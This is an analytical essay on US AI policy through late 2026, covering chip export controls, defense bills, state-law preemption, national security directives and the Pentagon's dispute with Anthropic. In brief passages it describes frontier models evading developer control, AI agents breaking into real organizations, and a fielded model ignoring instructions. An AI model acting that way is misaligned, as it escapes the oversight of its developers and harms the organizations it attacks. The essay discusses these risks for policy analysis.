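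The administration's actions fit Sullivan's version better. In September 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he announced that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as chips was no longer enough. Eighteen days later OSTP published the AI Bill of Rights, and sweeping chip controls followed in October. Fear of China was very strong in one part of the White House but had little effect on what another part wrote about rights. The private remarks are therefore good evidence only about export controls.

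Rivalry with China seems to have mattered under Biden as well as Trump. Both administrations wanted to beat China but disagreed about what else to do at the same time.

### The evidence that the rivalry is real

An adviser can rank competition with China first without believing that China has a secret AGI program. Xi told Communist Party leaders in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the party's newspaper as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri quotes all three statements, although he opposes the AI race. Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the 2025 speech, so Chinese leaders, too, treat competition and caution as compatible.

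The military case is even stronger. The US-China commission documented Chinese work on military AI, and China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that military AI could greatly change how wars are fought. He was urging countries not to seek military hegemony, but a Pentagon planner would be negligent to ignore his point about AI's effect on warfare.

China's silence about AGI is also less reassuring than it seems. American controls have limited its supply of chips, so it may be avoiding a race because it lacks the chips to compete. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. The latest five-year plan mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can mean broadly useful AI.

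Supporters of the competition framing also argue that a lead makes safety possible. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead for alignment work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in May 2026 that the United States could agree on an AI safety protocol with China only because it was ahead. There is some support for this argument in one of the models that Hatz reviews, in which the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched.

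Rendall and colleagues reply that racing takes time and money away from alignment research and makes cooperation and open debate harder. They also doubt that a government in the lead would use the extra time for safety. The US-China commission's 2024 proposal supports this doubt, because the commission called for a race to AGI and did not ask for any pause or test. The White House's 2026 agreements with developers are evidence against it only if they cause someone to delay a dangerous model.

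### Less attention, or a different description?

Rivalry could lower attention to a risk, or it could leave the attention unchanged and give officials a new reason for it. Both happened.

The advisory committee asked for funding for the AI Safety Institute under both presidents and changed only its reasons. The US-China commission justified a consumer consent rule as a defense against China, but the rule would protect consumers just as well if the reason were privacy. For risks like these, the competition framing mostly changed how the bodies described them, and it probably won support from people who had little interest in privacy arguments.

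Rivalry seems to have reduced attention to loss of control, partly by encouraging the assumption that superintelligence can be controlled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first country to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power. That would happen only if the country could control what it had built, so anyone who starts from the doctrine has already assumed that the control problem will be solved. This may be why the US-China commission's proposal never mentioned the problem.

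Others in Washington held the opposite belief but neglected the same danger. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan defined winning by market share and dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. If the contest is about selling chips and software, superintelligence and the danger of losing control of it hardly come up. People who held either view saw the problem only after agents hacked real organizations.

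Rivalry also reduced attention to risks when safeguards against them would delay American developers. The shorter testing period in Trump's June order is the clearest example, though lobbying contributed. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since warned that overreacting to "science fiction" fears could weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Harm to rights fared worst because it is the hardest to describe as a foreign threat. Privacy could remain a priority when the buyer of the data was Chinese, but biased policing could not, because the agency that causes the harm is American. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* offers another explanation: talk of existential risk draws attention and rules away from people whom AI already harms. This may help explain the Super Intelligence Force's list, which includes model control but not discrimination.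 It cannot explain the advisory committee's January 2025 draft, where rights harm fell sharply and loss of control did not appear.

Rivalry partly caused the differences in ranking. It helped create some of the bodies and set the questions they studied, and it made them more likely to prioritize risks that officials could blame on an adversary. The largest changes within a single body had more immediate causes, such as a new president in 2025 and the hacking incidents of 2026.

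## Which advice became binding, and which risks were left without a rule

Most of the binding federal rules that match the advisers' recommendations are meant to keep technology from China. The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to writing stricter limits into the annual defense act. Federal law still did not require developers to test a frontier model before releasing it, and no statute limited when federal agents may use facial recognition to search for someone.

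### Why advice on competition becomes law more easily

The defense act is the safest bill for an adviser who wants a new law, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Few members want to vote against a bill that covers military pay, which would rise by 3.6 percent in fiscal 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). A proposal attached to the act needs a sponsor and the consent of a few committee leaders, but not a majority of its own.

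By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Leaders then negotiate a single text that other members have little chance to change, so lobbyists know to write to those leaders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees.

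Advice is also easier to adopt when it is written as finished legal text, because committee staff can copy it into a bill. The National Security Commission on AI drafted its own legislative text, and by its own count Congress put 19 of its recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* show that the same act contained the National AI Initiative Act. So the defense act can include subjects far from defense, but the people who decide what goes into it spend most of their time on the military.

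Privacy and civil rights bills usually go through the commerce and judiciary committees, which have no annual deadline, and each bill has to win floor time and votes on its own. In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor bill failed in 2024 before the committee voted on it. Lawmakers could not agree on whether a federal law should override stronger state laws, or whether individuals should be able to sue.

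Yet in April 2024 Congress banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries. The House had approved the bill 414 to 0, and it became law as part of a foreign aid package. The failed privacy bills would have covered the same brokers and much of the same data. This bill probably succeeded mainly because it targeted foreign buyers, though it was also much shorter and cost American companies less.

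Measures meant to counter China can still be left out of the defense act. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have the GAIN AI Act removed. That bill would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Republican leaders also failed that fall to add a moratorium on state AI laws, although supporters argued that America needed one to beat China.

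### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls are the clearest case of advice on competing with China becoming binding rules. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to send certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The administration tightened the thresholds a year later, after NVIDIA had designed slower chips that fell just below them.

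In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export licensing to most of the world and, for the first time, applied it to the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. It had been the closest the government had come to a binding rule on frontier models themselves, though it only governed who could obtain them and did not address whether they were safe.

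Trump, who talked about winning the AI race more than any president before him, then loosened the controls on chips. In December 2025 he announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States got 25 percent of the proceeds. A month later, the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for such chips case by case. To compete with China, supporters of the sales wanted it to depend on American chips, while opponents wanted it to have fewer chips.

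By then Chinese companies were also getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued an interim final rule to stop this. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out what has required a license since November 19:

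- advanced chips for any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo
- advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment

The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release (BIS (2026)), which is an odd thing for an agency to disclose about its own regulation. A year earlier, members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had complained that the Commerce Department could not both promote exports and police them, and the White House seems to have agreed in this case.

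A later administration could repeal the rule without asking Congress, which is one reason lawmakers wanted a statute. By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the defense act. Each bill resembles an earlier proposal from an advisory body.

| Bill | What it would do | Earlier advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses | US-China commission, 2025: fixed denials and supervised cloud access |
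| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad | US-China commission, 2025: tracking technology in chips |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls | National Security Commission on AI, 2021: joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan |

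Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the bills for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the bills needed. The same day, Scott told a hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NVIDIA's chief executive conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China.

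None of this was law yet. The leaders had not released the final text, and the GAIN AI Act had looked likely to pass a year earlier. But the advisers had made more progress on chips than on any other subject.

### Other AI provisions in the defense acts

The defense acts have done less about AI systems themselves, mostly setting rules for what the Pentagon buys. The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep models from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems and to write security standards for the AI it buys. Both provisions address misuse, mainly by spies and hackers. Another provision creates a team to develop a common way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models, which should help prevent accidents.

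The most surprising provision, section 1535 of the same act, required the secretary of defense to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AGI and other AI more advanced than any existing system might develop, and how the Pentagon should adopt and govern such systems and limit their risks. It must also assess what rivals such as China are doing. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

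In 2024, the US-China commission asked Congress to pay for a race to AGI. Congress instead ordered a committee to study the risks as well as the race. The only binding requirement is that the committee write a report. It can meet in private because all its members are officials.

Lawmakers have been more cautious about prohibitions. The act for fiscal 2025 included a statement of policy that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons, but the statement does not prohibit anything. In June 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans, and hoped to get it into the fiscal 2027 act, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed were planning a similar bill. Three advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to require human involvement in the use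 of autonomous weapons, while the robotics industry wanted limits on buying Chinese robots. The final text was still unpublished in early December, so it was unclear which of these requests had succeeded.

### A law against fake intimate images

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and competition with China played no part in its passage. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2.

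This law covers both misuse and a loss of privacy, so it counts against the idea that Congress will protect people from AI only when a foreign enemy is involved. But several things made it easier to pass than most rights protections. The offender is usually a private individual, and the victims, many of them teenage girls, could tell Congress what had happened to them. Melania Trump campaigned for it. The costs fall on websites, not on the companies that train frontier models.

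Congress has passed no similar law for people who lose benefits because an agency's software wrongly flags them for fraud, a harm the government causes without intending to.

Free speech groups criticized the removal rule because websites with only 48 hours to decide may also take down lawful images. But they objected to how the rule protected victims, and hardly anyone in Congress argued that protecting them would put the United States at a disadvantage.

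### The order against state AI laws

States have passed most of the US laws that protect people from AI, and the White House has used the rivalry with China as an argument against them. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He argued that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, and that 50 different sets of state rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

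The only state law he named is Colorado's, which requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. It resembles the 2022 AI Bill of Rights in many ways, but adds penalties. At the time of the order, Colorado had already delayed the law once, to June 30, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025).

Trump objected that the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The objection has merit in lending, where a model could predict defaults accurately and still approve one group less often, and a developer who fears a lawsuit might make it less accurate to even out approval rates. The objection is weaker for a hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce to mark women down. Its scores reproduce past hiring but are a poor measure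 of who would do the job well, so correcting them would make the tool more accurate.

The order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The law firm ZwillGen points out that this reverses the commission's earlier guidance. That guidance warned companies that biased algorithms could get them into legal trouble, whereas under the new theory they might get into trouble for correcting the bias.

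An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains that this one does not overturn any. The order instead puts pressure on states. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump made an exception for child safety, which fits the popularity of the Take It Down Act.

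The president issued the order only after Congress had refused to block state AI laws itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Governors and members of both parties opposed the moratorium. A draft of the order leaked on November 20, and the White House then apparently put it on hold as Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). So the competition argument did not persuade Congress to cancel protections that its members' own states had passed.

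### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force on AI, and the Democrat Lori Trahan presented a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would create federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for overriding some state laws.

The draft deals with loss of control more directly than any federal statute does. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways. The model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer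 or user. The draft also lists loss of control separately as a "critical safety incident", along with stolen model weights and failed safeguards. The break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed that summer would probably have counted as such incidents, though they did far too little damage to be catastrophes.

The draft would require developers to hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's testing center. *Transformer* considers this its best part, because the auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate as well as whether it follows them. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told *Transformer* that the version they planned to introduce would.

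The standard the auditors would apply is more debatable, because they would accept a company's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that benefit to justify a considerable chance of disaster, and it would have little evidence for its estimate of either. The duties would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a fixed limit that will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Gladstone AI had admitted two years earlier that its own proposal had the same weakness.

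Under the draft, the testing center's first purpose would be to ensure America's "continued leadership" in AI research and evaluation, and the center would have to examine foreign competitors' systems. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out anything that results from lawful federal government activity, which could exclude most military uses.

In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, so an employer who buys a hiring tool would probably remain subject to state discrimination law. Critics feared that the ban would also block some child safety laws and prevent states from strengthening their rules on frontier models. Supporters replied that waiting for a better bill could waste years.

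The draft was unlikely to pass from the start. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, several AI safety groups opposed it, and senior Republicans thought it overrode too few state laws. Congress had still not agreed on any such law by late October. Democrats won the November elections, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

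### Rules for national security agencies

The budget office's rules for federal AI leave out national security systems, which have had their own rules since October 2024. That month Biden signed a national security memorandum, NSM-25, with a framework that told defense and intelligence agencies which uses of AI were off limits. The National Security Commission on AI had declined to draw such lines three years earlier. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

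- track or target people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or disability
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervision
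- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Agencies had to test and assess the risks of a longer list of high-impact uses, but their own officials could waive these requirements. The ACLU objected that this left the agencies to police themselves, and outsiders could not check how often they granted waivers. Still, the list gave inspectors and conscientious employees something specific to cite.

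Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new directive calls the old memorandum "an outdated document" that burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Agencies must now adopt AI faster, bring in the most advanced models from several companies, and make sure their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". The defense secretary must issue a new directive on autonomous weapons. Companies need prior approval to disable, degrade or change a system that American forces depend on.

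Trump also promised that the national security agencies would never use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unlawful surveillance against the American people". The White House's summary repeats none of the specific bans from 2024. The surveillance promise covers only "unlawful" surveillance, and agencies may lawfully buy a great deal of personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The 2024 list used the same word in places, but its bans on inferring emotions and religion also covered practices that no statute prohibits.

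The directive still clearly covers control of AI systems, but its protection of rights became more general. The ban on unapproved changes may even create a safety problem. If a model in the field starts ignoring instructions, the developer must get permission before fixing it. Requiring permission may be sensible during a battle, but only if someone is available to answer quickly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

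The rule about unapproved changes addressed a dispute that had become public a few months earlier. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon since 2025, including on classified networks. It wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. When neither side compromised in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that label to protect the military from adversaries who might sabotage its systems through suppliers.

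Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because AI can combine location records, browsing histories and other data that the government buys legally into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The National Security Commission on AI had warned about this in 2021. Amodei also pointed out that the Pentagon's threats were contradictory, since officials were calling Anthropic a danger to national security while considering a law that would force it to supply Claude because the military needed it.

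The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and already had a policy on autonomous weapons. Its main argument was that elected officials and the law should set the limits on military force, and that a contractor able to refuse a use it dislikes might do so during a crisis. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side and later became one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, would have had to plan operations around a company's terms of service.

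The Pentagon's principle is sound, since few people would want arms makers to choose a country's wars, but it works only where there is a law to apply. The autonomous weapons policy is a directive that the secretary can rewrite, and Trump has since ordered him to do so. No statute forbids the government from using AI to analyze purchased data on millions of Americans. On both subjects, Anthropic's contract terms substituted for rules that Congress had not written. They were a weak substitute because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

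Even if the Pentagon was right about the contract, that did not make Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company. In June, *Transformer* relayed reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive hacking. If so, at least one part of the department trusted the company's technology.

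Federal courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Taken literally, that reasoning could apply to any developer that updates its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

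Both cases are about the label. Whichever side wins, Congress will still have to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons and AI surveillance.

### Testing, and reports of military accidents

No federal law requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or for resistance to human control. Executive Order 14409 and the September 2026 accord are voluntary. The government came closest in October 2023, when Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report the results of their own safety tests, but Trump revoked it. State laws fill part of the gap. California requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring audits of whether companies follow their own plans.

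Industry opposition doesn't fully explain why there is no federal requirement. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluations of the most capable models by the government's testing center, which would not have the power to block a release. That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also urged Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Even if testing were required, officials would still have to decide what happens when a model fails, the issue on which companies and safety groups disagree most.

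No rule requires the Pentagon to tell the public about accidents with military AI, such as a system picking the wrong target or ignoring a command. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, but those reports go to the congressional defense committees. The Pentagon has a good reason for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness, but it could withhold the details and still publish the number and general type of accidents. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether testing has improved since the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence found it inadequate in 2021.

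### Privacy, face recognition and remedies

The United States still has no general privacy law. Federal rules cover particular kinds of data, such as medical and credit records, and many states have their own laws. The US-China commission's proposal to require data brokers to get consent before any sale would go further than the 2024 ban on sales to adversaries, but by early December it had been public for less than three weeks.

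No federal statute governs face recognition, but a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems and assess their effects on civil rights. The memo does not specify when agents may run a face recognition search, and a future budget director can withdraw it. Members of Congress have introduced bills since 2020 to pause federal use of the technology, but none has become law. Some cities and states restrict it, though their rules apply to local police, not federal agents.

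A person's legal options after a mistake therefore depend on who made it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued under federal civil rights law, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to make arrests based only on a face recognition match. Bringing a similar case against a federal agent is much harder, because the Supreme Court has narrowed the right to sue federal officers for violating the Constitution. Neither the budget office's memo nor Trump's executive orders on AI create rights that people can enforce in court.

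Software can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it, and the main legal tool against this is a claim based on unequal effects. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give such claims low priority. Together with his order against state laws like Colorado's, this puts pressure on both the federal agencies and the states that might otherwise have helped people harmed by biased software.

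### The risks of racing

The National Security Commission on AI warned in 2021 that competition could push countries to field untested systems. No federal law addresses that risk, and nothing requires the government or a company to slow down when a lead is large enough to allow it or when a system seems unsafe.

Some experts argue that chip controls are the missing safety rule. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the reasoning of Anthropic and others who fear AI that can build its own successors. They argue that if such AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing development, the United States can safely slow down only if China has to do the same. The firm estimates that strict controls would give the United States twelve times China's computing power in 2027, instead of six. By 2030 the lead could be anywhere from five to seventeen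 times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and his allies think tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

But the three chip bills, as Faisal describes them, do not require anyone to use a larger lead over China for testing or for research on controlling AI, and the leading companies still compete with one another. The chip controls could therefore make a safe slowdown possible without making it more likely.

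In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, called on Congress to create a commission to settle these questions (Baird, 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*). It would include lawmakers, former officials, AI developers, public interest representatives and independent experts, and would have six months to produce a first report. Meanwhile, she argued, the government should immediately require safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside AI companies. She modeled her proposal on the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, when a private task force drew up plans within six months and the later 9/11 Commission turned many of them into law.

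Baird wants the commission to answer four questions: what the federal government should be able to do, what developers and users of AI are responsible for, how they should share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. She includes agreements with China, which she thinks has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. She also notes that NIST is not a regulator.

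Another commission could easily become a reason to wait. The United States has had plenty of advice on AI since 2018, and advisers raised most of the gaps above years ago. But recommendations from a commission that includes the chairs of the relevant committees would be more likely than most to become law. Much would depend on how Congress wrote the commission's mandate. None of Baird's four questions mentions discrimination, surveillance or wrongful arrest, although the one about the responsibilities of AI users could cover them. Past commissions have mostly written about what Congress told them to study, so anyone who wants this one to take up those harms should ask Congress to name them in the statute.
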